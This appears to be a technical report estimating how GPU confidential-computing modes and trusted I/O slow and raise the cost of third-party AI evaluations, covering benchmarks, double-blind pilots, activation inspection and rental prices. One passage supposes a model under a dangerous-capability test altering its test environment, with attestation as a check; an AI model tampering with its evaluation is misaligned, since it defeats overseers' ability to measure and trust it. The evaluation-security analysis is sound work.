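According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, trusted I/O needs support from the processor as well as the GPU, and any PCIe switch between them must let encrypted traffic through. Intel states that its Xeon 6 processors support trusted I/O under the name TDX Connect. Asad and Grunseid's B200 server and Yin and Wang's B300 server both had Xeon 6 processors, so the processors and GPUs in both servers probably supported trusted I/O.

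The software needed for trusted I/O was missing. Firmware has to manage the encryption keys, the host's operating system has to call that firmware, the virtual machine's operating system has to admit the GPU, and NVIDIA's driver has to stop using its bounce buffers. Asad and Grunseid describe this support as "not yet shipping on this stack".

### Identity, encryption and admission

Trusted I/O combines three standards, which do their work one after another.

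SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) establishes which device is at the other end of the link. The device proves its identity with a certificate, and the two sides agree on session keys, even though the host could read or alter their messages. NVIDIA's current confidential mode uses SPDM between its driver and the GPU. With trusted I/O, the GPU instead uses SPDM with a security manager that comes with the processor. On AMD servers this manager is firmware on a separate security coprocessor, and on Intel servers it is the TDX module, which runs in a protected mode of the main processor.

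Williams (2025), in *[GIT PULL] PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication*, a request to merge the first such code into Linux, explains why an ordinary Linux driver can't take this role. The virtual machine doesn't trust the host's operating system, so it can't rely on that system for information about a device, but it can rely on the security manager.

PCIe IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) then protects the traffic. The security manager installs keys at both ends of the link, where circuits encrypt, decrypt and check the data as it passes. IDE by itself protects against someone who taps the circuit board, but it does not give the GPU access to the virtual machine's private memory.

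TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) grants that access. The Linux kernel's *kernel/linux.git/drivers/pci/tsm.c, branch v7.2-rc5* (2025), the change history of the code that coordinates these steps, describes the sequence:

1. The host assigns the GPU to one virtual machine, and the GPU enters a state called LOCKED, which fixes its configuration.
2. The virtual machine requests a report on the GPU and checks it. The host carries these messages but has no say in their content.
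3. If the virtual machine accepts the GPU, the GPU moves to a state called RUN and can read and write private memory.

The order matters because the host could otherwise change the GPU's settings after the check. K.V (2026), in *[RFC PATCH v4 00/11] coco/TSM*, proposed Arm's version for Linux. In this version, the virtual machine enables direct memory access only after attestation succeeds.

### The same copy without a bounce buffer

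With trusted I/O, a block of model weights would reach the GPU like this:

1. The driver gives the GPU's copy engine the address of the block in private memory.
2. The copy engine requests the block over PCIe.
3. The processor checks that the GPU belongs to this virtual machine, and the memory controller decrypts the block.
4. Circuits at the processor's end of the link encrypt the data, and circuits at the GPU's end decrypt and check them.
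5. The copy engine writes the plaintext to GPU memory.

With trusted I/O, processor cores no longer read the block, encrypt it with AES-GCM or write it to shared memory, and the copy engine no longer needs a separate decryption step. The link hardware also keeps its own message counters, so software doesn't have to encrypt messages in the order it will send them.

*[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM* (Kardashevskiy, 2026), a set of patches from AMD, includes one that stops Linux from forcing a bounce buffer on devices admitted through TDISP. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's driver manages its own bounce buffers, separate from the kernel's, so NVIDIA has to change the driver for its GPUs as well.

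### Which costs would fall

| Cost | Measured size | Expected effect of trusted I/O | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow copies | 11 GB/s instead of 55 on a B300 | Mostly removed | Yin and Wang |
| Encryption by the processor | Up to 77% of a core on a B200 | Removed for GPU traffic | Asad and Grunseid |
| Blocked copies | 34–39% of throughput in unadapted SGLang | Mostly removed, if the driver restores asynchronous copies | Asad and Grunseid |
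| Kernel launches | 12 µs extra per launch on one B200 | Uncertain | Asad and Grunseid |
| Delay per exchange between GPUs | 10–15 µs on B300s | Probably unchanged | Verma and Drean |
| NVLink encryption | 11–18% of copy bandwidth on B200s | Unchanged | Asad and Grunseid |
| Lost multicast | Not measured separately | Unchanged | – |

Encrypted PCIe might still be somewhat slower than plain PCIe. If it lost the same share of its bandwidth as encrypted NVLink did, a B300 would copy at 45 to 49 GB/s, about four times its current rate in confidential mode. This estimate is only an analogy, since PCIe and NVLink are different links. Pinned memory should also regain its usual advantage, since the GPU could read it directly.

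Copies should also stop blocking the thread that requests them, because that thread would no longer have to encrypt or decrypt anything. Serving software could then overlap its decode steps again without being adapted.

Trusted I/O's effect on the launch delay is harder to predict. In principle, the GPU could again read its commands directly from private memory, which would shorten their route. Most of the delay comes from set-up, some of which may also serve the bounce buffer. But the delay doubles when a second Blackwell GPU joins the group, even though each GPU's PCIe link stays the same, so at least the added delay probably has another cause. Verma and Drean expect that NVIDIA can fix the launch delay, but they don't claim that trusted I/O would fix it.

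Trusted I/O concerns PCIe, so it would change neither NVLink encryption nor the loss of multicast, which Verma and Drean call structural.

### How much throughput is left to gain

The factor 1 ÷ (1 − L), which gives the extra cost of an overhead L, also sets a ceiling on the throughput that trusted I/O could add:

| Server | Overhead now | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 on eight B200s, adapted SGLang, 2,048-token answers | 3.6% | 3.7% |
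| Qwen3.5-397B on B300s, adapted SGLang, NVIDIA's worst result | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-8B on one B200, unadapted SGLang, 64 requests | 38.9% | 64% |

An evaluator with adapted software therefore has little to gain from trusted I/O in ordinary serving, and less than the table suggests if NVLink causes part of the remaining loss. Evaluators can already get most of the 64% gain for unadapted SGLang by moving the readback to a worker thread. Trusted I/O would make that change unnecessary, which would help an evaluator who must use a particular release unmodified.

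vLLM could gain more, because Yin and Wang's worker thread closed only part of its gap. With 128 requests on a B300, the patched server would need to become 18% faster to match the unprotected one, and with 512 requests 9% faster. Trusted I/O might close some of that gap by letting copies overlap on the GPU again. Speculative decoding, with its extra exchanges, is another candidate.

Trusted I/O would speed up loading by less than the copy rates suggest. A terabyte of weights spread evenly over eight links would take about 11 seconds to copy at the B300's present rate and a little over 2 seconds at full speed, but reading it from disk would probably take longer than either. Raw transfer also accounts for very little of the loading time with vLLM's default loader, so loading would be noticeably faster only if many small staged copies took up the rest of that time. Data from the disk would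 still pass through the kernel's bounce buffer unless the disk also supported TDISP.

The gain is much larger for a server that keeps weights in main memory, because the link can limit its speed throughout the run. In Tan and colleagues' test on an H100, confidential mode cut throughput by up to 88% for a model that didn't fit on the GPU. Trusted I/O should reduce that loss to roughly the share of bandwidth the link loses to encryption. Restoring a KV cache from main memory would speed up for the same reason.

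### Models on two servers

Trusted I/O on the GPUs alone would remove only part of the overhead when a model spans two servers. In the earlier estimate, eight GPUs shared each 1.8 MB exchange, which took 0.14 milliseconds, with about 0.11 spent on copies through the bounce buffers and 0.03 on network encryption. At the unprotected speed, the copies would take about 0.04 milliseconds. If every layer were split across the servers, 120 exchanges would add 9 milliseconds to a 40-millisecond step instead of 17, and the overhead would fall from 30% to about 18%.

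Removing most of the remaining overhead would also require bringing the network card into the trusted area. Confidential mode now blocks direct transfers between the card and GPU memory, but Asad and Grunseid expect them to work on a platform where both devices support TDISP. The data would still need to be encrypted on the network, because IDE protects only the PCIe link. If the card did that encryption in hardware, the transfer would bypass the processor, and two confidential servers could exchange data much as ordinary ones do.

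### Status in late 2026

Linux support arrived in pieces. Williams submitted the shared framework for Linux 6.19 in December 2025, together with link encryption for AMD's version of trusted I/O, SEV-TIO. That code did not yet let a virtual machine use a device through private memory. Kardashevskiy lists four phases:

1. link encryption on the host
2. the lock and accept steps
3. secure memory access, which needs changes to the host's virtualisation software
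4. device attestation

AMD's February 2026 patches covered the second phase. AMD has also published its own version of the kernel with host support. Kardashevskiy tested the patches on real devices but reported no speeds.

Intel was further behind. It had expected the host software would probably not be ready until later in 2025. Xu (2026), in *[PATCH v2 00/31] PCI/TSM*, submitted patches for TDX Connect link encryption in March 2026 and called the plan to include them in Linux 7.1 "quite aggressive". Xu describes link encryption as a prerequisite for assigning trusted devices, which the patches do not yet support. In July, someone on the kernel mailing list was still suggesting corrections to the patches.

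As of the fifth test release of Linux 7.2, in mid-2026, the main trusted I/O file had not changed since November 2025. It contained the host's operations but only placeholders for the virtual machine's, so standard Linux almost certainly could not complete the process at that point. Torvalds (2026) announced a test release of version 7.4 on 8 November in *Linux 7.4-rc2*. It is unclear whether 7.3 or 7.4 added the missing parts.

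A cloud provider could use a modified kernel to offer trusted I/O before standard Linux supports it. NVIDIA's notes for driver 580 listed a vendor's modified kernel as the minimum for confidential mode on Intel hosts. But the 580 driver used a bounce buffer for its single-GPU mode, and the studies with 595 drivers found one still in use. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* listed trusted I/O among the features Intel is adding as it concentrates on TDX, which suggests that Intel still considered the work unfinished.

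There is even less evidence for trusted network cards. Asad and Grunseid treat such a card as a future possibility, and Yin and Wang leave TDISP for later work.

No one appears to have published a measurement of a language model running over trusted I/O on a real GPU, so the gains above are estimates. Verma and Drean write that the gap "should close substantially", which is reasonable for blocked copies but goes beyond the evidence for launches. An evaluator whose provider advertises trusted I/O can check whether it is in use by timing one large copy from pinned memory in a single CUDA context. On a B300, a rate of about 11 GB/s would suggest that the copy went through the bounce buffer, and a rate near 50 GB/s would suggest that it took the direct route.

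### Accelerators from other companies

According to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, an early 2026 survey by elsiejang1, NVIDIA's GPUs seem to be the only widely used AI accelerators with their own confidential mode. AMD's Instinct GPUs can join a confidential virtual machine through SEV-TIO, but they have no protected area on the GPU itself, so security depends on the processor and the PCIe link. In a 2025 white paper cited by the survey, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs treat such designs as a fallback and warn that attackers may be able to infer secrets from side effects such as timing. AMD's approach also requires trusted I/O, so the unfinished Linux work matters more for AMD's GPUs than for NVIDIA's, which can use bounce buffers in the meantime.

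Google's TPUs have secure boot and a hardware root of trust, but a Google representative confirmed at an October 2025 workshop that they did not support confidential computing on the chip. Amazon isolates customers through its Nitro system and offers attestation, but the survey found no equivalent of NVIDIA's mode on its Trainium and Inferentia chips. Confidential computing depends on whether the chip can lock out the host and prove that it has done so. For both companies, the survey instead points to the lack of memory encryption on the chip, which is a poor test because NVIDIA's large server GPUs don't encrypt their memory either.

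The survey gives no performance figures for these alternatives to compare with the results for Hopper and Blackwell. A developer that normally serves its model on TPUs or Trainium would have to port it to NVIDIA GPUs for a confidential evaluation, and the evaluator would need to check that the ported version gives the same answers.

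## How different kinds of evaluation are slowed

In 2026, Google put a Gemini model on an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode so that outside groups could test it. The model and the test questions were both secret, which the project's organisers describe as a first. An earlier trial, in 2024, used a public model and public questions. Neither project measured how much confidential mode slowed the evaluation, so for most kinds of evaluation the best guide is a speed benchmark with a similar workload.

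### The 2024 trial with GPT-2

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a trial by OpenMined, a nonprofit, with Anthropic and staff from the UK AI Safety Institute. An enclave is another name for a machine protected in this way. Each side used OpenMined's program PySyft to upload its material and to review and approve the code that would run. GPT-2, a small public language model, stood in for one of Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, for a secret test. The trial ran on an H100 in Microsoft's Azure cloud, with AMD's SEV-SNP protecting the virtual machine.

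Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The team blamed immature software for those 71 seconds. They cited another source's figure of under 5% for the slowdown of the GPU itself, and reported no run with confidential mode off.

The trial used only five questions, which keep a GPU busy for a very short time, so it provides a baseline for the paperwork but not for the computing. Reviewing the code should take about as long for fifty thousand questions as for five, so GPU time would make up most of the total time in a large evaluation.

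### The Gemini pilot

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) announced Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Gemini. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) went first, using unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry body that maintains benchmarks, and Singapore's AI safety institute followed with its own prompts.

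*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' technical report, states that the model ran on one H100 with 80 GB of memory, in a Google Cloud virtual machine protected by Intel TDX. The MLCommons prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed and covered hazards such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers.

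The report gives no run time, number of prompts, throughput or scores. It states that the system operates with "less than 5% compute overhead", citing a 2023 NVIDIA blog post about the H100. Measurements on that chip vary too much to confirm or rule out that figure. Zhu and colleagues found losses of 2.3 to 6.8% for their two smaller models, while Wang and colleagues, who also used single H100s with Intel TDX on Google Cloud, reported 17.7% and 21.1%, or 15.0% and 17.5% as a share of normal throughput. Gemini ran on Google's own serving software, which none of the published benchmarks cover.

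Trask, Messing and colleagues write that the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, rather than the hardware's overhead. That may well be true for a small model on one GPU, but the only timings supporting it come from the GPT-2 trial.

The code review was also incomplete because Gemini's software includes proprietary components that AVERI could not inspect. AVERI agreed to this because rebuilding the model from open-source parts was too much work for the pilot. A rebuilt version might also run more slowly, since developers write their own GPU functions partly for speed.

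The pilot's model was far smaller than the largest models. Google does not publish the size of Flash-Lite, but the weights had to fit in 80 GB. At two bytes per parameter, that means fewer than 40 billion parameters, less than 4% of a trillion. The pilot also used a single GPU, so it avoided encrypted NVLink and the slower kernel launches of groups of Blackwell GPUs. Availability may explain the choice of machine, since Tinfoil (2026), a competitor, wrote in March that Google Cloud's confidential GPU machines came with only one H100. Trask, Messing and colleagues name clusters of many servers as the next step, which would depend on the network path that the main studies have not timed.

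### Matching evaluations to measured loads

The table pairs each of three common kinds of evaluation with the closest measured load. The pairing is an inference, because the benchmarks did not include evaluations, and Asad and Grunseid used random data for their sweeps of MiniMax-M2.7.

| Evaluation | Closest measured load | Overhead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, short questions | 1,024-token prompts, 256-token answers; adapted SGLang, 8 B200s | 14% | Asad and Grunseid |
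| Multiple choice, long prompts | 4k- to 32k-token prompts, 256-token answers; adapted SGLang, 4 or 8 B200s | 2–15% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Long written reasoning | 1,024-token prompts, 2,048-token answers; adapted SGLang, 8 B200s | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Long written reasoning | 128 requests at once; unadapted vLLM, 8 B300s | 32% | Verma and Drean |
| Agents, few at once | 1–8 requests at once; adapted SGLang, 8 B200s | None measurable | Asad and Grunseid |
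| Agents, few at once | 1–4 requests at once; unadapted vLLM, 8 B300s | 48–57% | Verma and Drean |

### Multiple-choice tests

Nearly all the computation in a multiple-choice test is prefill, because the model reads a question, often after several worked examples, and returns at most one letter. Some testers compare the probabilities the model assigns to each option instead of having it return a letter.

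With adapted software, tests with one-letter answers are probably the worst case in percentage terms for a model split across GPUs. Confidential mode added about 25 milliseconds per request to MiniMax-M2.7 on eight B200s, where a request with a 256-token answer took 150 milliseconds of the server's time without it. If a one-letter answer took half as long, the same delay would raise the time from 75 to 100 milliseconds, cutting throughput by 25%. This is an illustration, because no one has published a test with such short answers, and the delay could shrink when the server reads several prompts together.

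In absolute terms the delay is small. For 10,000 questions, 25 milliseconds each comes to about four minutes.

Long prompts make the way the model is split more important. Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax and Qwen3.5-397B with prompts of about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens and the same answer length throughout. Subtracting the time per request at the shortest prompt from the time at the longest leaves roughly the time needed to read 28,672 more tokens:

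| Model | Attention split across GPUs | Mode off | Mode on | Throughput lost on the extra text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Yes, two | 329 ms | 402 ms | 18% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | No | 1,015 ms | 1,002 ms | None measurable |

A test with long prompts could lose nearly a fifth of its throughput under one arrangement and nothing under the other. These figures come from single runs of two different models, with SGLang's overlapping of steps turned off. With overlapping on and MiniMax split eight ways, 32k-token prompts caused no measurable loss, although an extra 73 milliseconds per request should have caused a loss of about 4%. Evaluators using long prompts should therefore time both arrangements before choosing one.

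Software that hasn't been adapted to confidential computing may be slowed relatively little when the answer is a single letter, because most of its delay recurs at every decode step and such an answer takes only one. Long questions should also add little delay for models that fit on one GPU. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, reports less than 1% added latency for Qwen-32B on an H100 with inputs of about 8,000 tokens.

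### Long written reasoning

A hard mathematics problem may take a few hundred tokens to state and many thousands to solve. On adapted software, confidential computing slows such long answers the least. MiniMax ran about 3% slower with answers of 2,048 tokens. At the same throughput, an answer of 16,384 tokens would take about 6.5 seconds of the server's time, and the 25-millisecond delay per request would add 0.4%. This assumes that nothing else slows down as the answer grows, which holds only while the KV cache fits in GPU memory.

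Software that hasn't been adapted doesn't get this benefit. Gemma 4 31B took about 4 milliseconds longer per step on one B300, for both short and long texts. That adds more than a minute to each 16,384-step answer.

Because answers vary in length, the server may spend a long time at the end of a run on a few very long ones. Adapted software loses almost no speed with so few requests, but unadapted vLLM took about twice as long per token when it ran Kimi K2.6 with one to four requests. Starting with the problems likely to need the longest answers would shorten this phase.

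### Agents that use tools

An agent works in turns. In each turn, it writes a command, a tool runs it, and the agent reads the result. A programming task may take a hundred turns, and the text the model has to keep track of grows with each one. No one appears to have published a benchmark of an agent running in confidential mode, so the available benchmarks match this kind of evaluation less closely than the other two.

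The server treats each of an agent's turns as a new request, so the delay at the start of a request recurs every turn. Suppose an agent takes 100 turns and writes 300 tokens in each. At MiniMax's normal speed of 5.8 milliseconds per token with one request, the writing takes 174 seconds. If confidential mode delays each turn's first token by 33 to 60 milliseconds, as it did for Nemotron on released SGLang without overlapping steps, it adds 3 to 6 seconds, or 2 to 3%.

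A lone agent slows down much more on unadapted vLLM. Verma and Drean measured a 118% rise in the time between tokens for Kimi K2.6 with one request. The same rise would turn those 174 seconds into 379. If the tools also ran for 174 seconds, the whole task would take only 59% longer, because the GPU's confidential mode doesn't slow tools that run on the processor or elsewhere. But the evaluator still pays for the GPUs while the tools run.

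Running many agents at once reduces both problems. NVIDIA's runs of Qwen3.5-397B with 8,192-token prompts and 1,024-token answers are probably the best stand-in for a busy server full of agents mid-task. Confidential computing slowed those runs by 1.0 to 3.6% on adapted software. Unlike in those runs, a server running real agents normally keeps the KV cache from earlier turns, so it has to process only the new text.

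That advantage depends on all the agents' caches fitting in GPU memory. If they don't fit, the server may move an agent's cache to main memory while the agent waits for a slow tool, and restoring it is slow in confidential mode. The number of agents should therefore be kept low enough to avoid this.

The tools also need protection. If they run outside the confidential virtual machine, the commands and results leave it and may reveal the test. If they run inside, their disk and network traffic passes through the Linux kernel's bounce buffer. The main studies did not time either arrangement.

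Trask, Messing and colleagues suggest that attestation could help in dangerous tests, such as tests of hacking ability, because the machine would stop if the model altered its test environment and the software no longer matched the attested version. Attestation normally covers what the machine loaded at launch, so catching later changes would require checks during the run. These checks would slow the run somewhat, but the researchers don't estimate by how much.

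### Looking inside the model

Some evaluators study a model's activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer produces, as well as its answers. They may record the activations to check whether the model represents a statement as false while asserting it, or change them to see how the answer changes. This is the only kind of evaluation with published timings for a very large model in confidential mode.

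*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports measurements that Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, made on the platform of Tinfoil, a confidential-hosting firm. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200s. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would need 1.49 TB, more than the server's 1.13 TB of GPU memory, so the test must have used a compressed version, probably at one byte per parameter.

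The inspection tool was vllm-lens, an open-source addition to vLLM from the UK's AI Security Institute. It attaches hooks, short pieces of Python code that copy out the activations as each layer runs. Replaying a CUDA graph repeats only the recorded GPU work and skips the hooks, so vllm-lens has to turn graphs off and use eager mode.

| Configuration | Mode off (s) | Mode on (s) | Extra time | Extra time for GLM-5.1 |
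|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM with CUDA graphs | 0.445 | 0.494 | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| vLLM in eager mode, no vllm-lens | 1.589 | 2.114 | 33.1% | Not given |
| vLLM in eager mode with vllm-lens | 1.567 | 2.168 | 38.3% | 33.4% |

McCann-Sayles and Verma report that confidential mode made GLM-5.1 take 6.7% longer for ordinary serving and 33.4% longer for inspection, which lowers throughput by 6% and 25% respectively. They also give the model's overhead as 33 to 38%, but that range probably combines two models. Only the 6.7% and 33.4% are labeled as GLM's in their table, and the other percentages and the times in seconds appear to come from a second model that they don't name.

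The middle row of the table is the control, which uses eager mode without hooks. Confidential mode added 0.525 seconds there, compared with 0.601 seconds with the hooks in place, so eager mode accounts for about 87% of the added time. The hooks' share is uncertain because, with confidential mode off, the server ran slightly faster with vllm-lens than without it, which must be noise. The control used the unnamed model, but GLM-5.1 should behave the same way because vllm-lens forces eager mode on it too.

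Most of the total slowdown comes from inspecting the model rather than from encryption. Even with confidential mode off, inspecting the unnamed model took 3.5 times as long as serving it normally (1.567 ÷ 0.445). Confidential mode multiplied that time by 1.38, for a total of 4.9 times as long. An evaluator who would otherwise run vllm-lens on an ordinary server would see only the 1.38-fold slowdown from using confidential mode.

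OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), the page for a November event in Brussels, advertises "5–7% extra inference time on a 744-billion-parameter model". That fits the result for ordinary serving. But the event was partly about audits that go deeper than questions and answers, and with the current tool, the relevant figure for those audits is the 33%.

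The slowdown could be worse on newer GPUs, because confidential mode delays kernel launches more on Blackwell, especially when a model runs on several GPUs. In Asad and Grunseid's eager-mode run of Qwen3.5-9B, confidential mode nearly doubled the time per token even on a single B200. A model of GLM-5.1's size has longer steps, which can hide more of the delay, but it also needs more launches and more GPUs. Its time per token might also double, and a short trial would show whether it does. An evaluator who uses vllm-lens can't avoid the problem by switching to the adapted versions of SGLang or TensorRT-LLM, because vllm-lens is built for vLLM.

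### Making inspection faster

McCann-Sayles and Verma propose keeping only the layers with hooks in eager mode and running the rest from CUDA graphs. They leave this as future work, but their timings allow a rough estimate. Suppose the evaluator hooks a tenth of the layers, and each layer contributes equally to the difference between graphs and eager mode:

- Mode off: 0.445 + 0.1 × (1.589 − 0.445) = 0.559 seconds.
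- Mode on: 0.494 + 0.1 × (2.114 − 0.494) = 0.656 seconds.

Confidential mode would then add 17% instead of 38%. Confidential inspection would run 3.3 times as fast as it does now (2.168 ÷ 0.656), which is the larger gain. The estimate ignores the work of the hooks. Engineers could in principle go further and write the copying as a GPU operation that the graph can record, with the processor collecting the results afterwards.

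The activations also have to leave the GPU through the bounce buffer. In a model that passes 7,168 two-byte numbers per token between layers, one layer's activations for an 8,192-token prompt take up 117 MB. An H200 in confidential mode can send that in about 12 milliseconds. Recording every layer of a 60-layer model would produce 7 GB, which would take about 0.7 seconds to send, compared with 0.13 seconds on an ordinary server. Recording only a few layers, or only the tokens that matter, keeps this delay small.

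Measuring how each part of the input affects the answer requires gradients, as fine-tuning does. Fine-tuning is therefore the closest comparison, and confidential mode reduced its throughput by 10 to 32%.

A real audit would also restrict what the evaluator can take away, since enough activations might reveal the model's design. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that releases useful signals but not raw parameters, followed by checks on everything that leaves the machine. It describes the confidential hardware as ready for use and the interface as still needing to be built and tested. Pour Demain has demonstrated an access-control layer of this kind, but McCann-Sayles and Verma give no separate timing for it.

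### Whether the scores stay the same

A fast evaluation is of little use if confidential mode changes its result. No published study appears to compare a model's benchmark scores on the same GPUs with the mode on and off. The closest is *Attestable Audits* (2025), which ran benchmarks on a prototype in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and found that they "yield expected results". Those enclaves run on CPUs, so the finding does not cover NVIDIA's confidential mode.

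Encryption itself should not affect the answers, because the GPU computes on the same decrypted numbers whether confidential mode is on or off, but the accompanying software changes could. When confidential mode disables multicast or disrupts automatic tuning, the server may add numbers in a different order, which can slightly change the rounding. If two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. Such differences should mostly cancel out over many questions.

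An evaluator can check whether confidential mode changes a model's answers by running a public benchmark with the mode on and off before loading the secret benchmark. The test should run several times in each mode with the same software and settings, because answers can also vary between runs in the same mode. Only a difference between modes larger than that variation would point to confidential mode as the cause.

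Time limits are a more serious risk for agents. If a task allows one hour and the server takes twice as long per token, the agent completes fewer turns and may fail a task it could have solved, so the score would reflect the server's speed. Limiting turns or tokens instead of time avoids this, as long as no tool has its own deadline.

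## What a confidential evaluation costs

At late-2026 rental prices, generating a billion tokens with MiniMax-M2.7 on eight B200s costs about $3,100 with confidential mode off and $3,300 with it on. Both figures come from the same formula:

GPU-hours = tokens ÷ (throughput × 3,600) × GPUs ÷ (1 − L) + GPU-hours for loading, set-up and idle time

cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

Throughput here means the output tokens the whole server produces per second with confidential mode off, and L is the overhead. These examples use a price of $8.50 an hour for one B200. Nebius, a cloud company that specialises in GPUs, listed that price for an ordinary rental in its *AI Cloud pricing* in late November 2026.

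### A billion tokens on eight B200s

With 128 concurrent requests, Asad and Grunseid's server produced 6,041.6 tokens per second with confidential mode off and 5,717.2 with it on. At these rates, producing a billion tokens on eight GPUs takes 46 hours, or 368 GPU-hours, with confidential mode off and 389 GPU-hours with it on.

The other two rows of the table apply less favourable ratios to the same server. Verma and Drean measured these ratios for Kimi K2.6 on unadapted vLLM, so the rows illustrate what such a loss would cost and do not predict how MiniMax would perform.

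| Case | Throughput kept | GPU-hours | Server time | Cost at $8.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode off | 100% | 368 | 46 hours | $3,130 |
| Mode on, adapted SGLang | 94.6% | 389 | 49 hours | $3,300 |
| Illustration: 32 requests, long prompts | 70% | 525 | 66 hours | $4,470 |
| Illustration: one request at a time | 46% | 800 | 100 hours | $6,800 |

In this test, a billion tokens is about 488,000 answers of 2,048 tokens each, with prompts of 1,024 tokens. An evaluation with longer prompts or shorter answers needs its own throughput figure, because the server spends more of its time processing prompts.

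The last row understates the cost for an evaluator who sends one question at a time. MiniMax produced only about 173 tokens per second that way with confidential mode off, so a billion tokens would take 12,900 GPU-hours and cost about $109,000 before any slowdown.

Asad and Grunseid also mention that developers working on the missing worker thread report penalties of 40 to 87% at high concurrency on other models. They don't say whether these penalties are lost throughput or added time. At 87%, the billion tokens would need about 690 GPU-hours if the penalty is added time and 2,800 if it is lost throughput.

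### Larger models

Suppose an evaluator asks Qwen3.5-397B 100,000 questions and the model gives short answers of 256 tokens each, with eight B200s handling 32 requests at once. At the measured rates, a run with prompts of about 4,000 tokens takes 66 GPU-hours with confidential mode off and 74 with it on, a difference of about $70. With prompts of about 32,000 tokens, the run takes 291 GPU-hours with the mode off and 297 with it on, a difference of about $46. Reading the longer prompts adds about $1,900 in either mode.

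A trillion-parameter model can't be budgeted the same way, because Verma and Drean published the share of throughput that Kimi K2.6 kept on eight B300s but not its tokens per second. The following estimate assumes 2,000 tokens per second with confidential mode off, a third of MiniMax's rate. A billion tokens would then need 1,111 GPU-hours, or $10,600 at Nebius's B300 price of $9.50. Unadapted vLLM kept 68% of its throughput with 128 requests, which would raise the cost to $15,500. If TensorRT-LLM really adds only 1% to the time per token, the extra cost would be about $100 instead of $5,000.

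### Rental prices and the confidential surcharge

Some providers charge extra for a confidential machine, and the surcharge can exceed the cost of the slowdown. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* lists a surcharge of about $0.98 an hour for an H100, plus small fees for processors and memory. For a machine with one H100, 26 virtual processors and 234 GiB of memory, the total surcharge is $1.10 an hour. CloudOptimo's price comparison, *a3 highgpu 1g vs a3 highgpu 4g*, lists that machine's ordinary price as $8,076 a month, or about $11.06 an hour, so the surcharge is about 10%.

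Microsoft's Azure appears to charge nothing extra for confidential computing in at least one region. CloudPrice lists a confidential machine with one H100 (*Standard NCC40ads H100 v5*) and the ordinary version (*Standard NC40ads H100 v5*) at the same price of $6.98 an hour in the East US 2 region.

A surcharge multiplies the effect of the overhead:

cost multiplier = (1 + surcharge) ÷ (1 − L)

Google's surcharge applies to the H100. If a provider charged the same 10% for B200s, the MiniMax run would cost 1.10 ÷ 0.946 = 1.16 times as much as an unprotected one. The surcharge would raise the extra cost from $180 to about $510.

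Ordinary changes in GPU rental prices are also larger than the confidential computing overhead on adapted software. Nebius raised its B200 price from $7.15 to $8.50 and its B300 price from $7.85 to $9.50 on 1 October 2026, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*, a Chinese news report. The confidential MiniMax run would have cost $2,780 in September, less than the unprotected run cost in November. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that these changes happened within one week and gives market prices of $9.52 for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300 on 28 November.

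Prices vary even more between providers. *NVIDIA B200 Pricing*, a comparison by the GPU cloud Beam, gives a median of $6.70 per B200-hour across 20 providers and $14.24 at Amazon. Paying Amazon's price instead of the median would multiply the cost by 2.1, about as much as a 53% overhead would. But an evaluator can't always choose the cheapest provider, because the developer has to accept the provider's hardware and location.

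### Paying for a whole server, or a whole month

A minimum rental period can cost far more than the overhead or a surcharge. Phala's *GPU TEE Marketplace* offers confidential B300s at $8.50 per GPU-hour, less than Nebius charges for ordinary ones, but the minimum rental is 30 days. Eight GPUs for 30 days cost $48,960, and a two-day evaluation would use one-fifteenth of that time.

The minimum matters less to an organisation that runs many evaluations. At MiniMax's speed in confidential mode on B200s, a server produces nearly 15 billion tokens in 30 days, so about fifteen evaluations of a billion tokens each would fill the month. Until the server is full, the slowdown adds no cost, because the evaluator has already paid for the idle hours. For models that fit on H200s, Phala's minimum is only 24 hours. Eight H200s cost $1,056 a day at its on-demand price of $5.50 per GPU-hour.

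For a model that needs many GPUs, renting several small confidential machines is not a good way around the whole-server requirement, because data moves slowly between them. *Confidential LLM Inference* cites a limit of about 3 GB/s between single-GPU confidential machines, compared with 40 GB/s between ordinary ones.

The evaluator also has to find an available server. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU in early 2026, and that customers were keeping the machines they already had. In such a market, the evaluator might not be able to rent a confidential server at any of these prices on the date of the evaluation.

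### Costs outside the throughput figure

Loading MiniMax's weights, about 129 GB in NVFP4, would take ten minutes with vLLM's default loader and cost $11 in GPU time. In the worst case, loading a trillion-parameter model would take 75 minutes and cost only $85 on eight B200s, although repeated restarts can increase the total.

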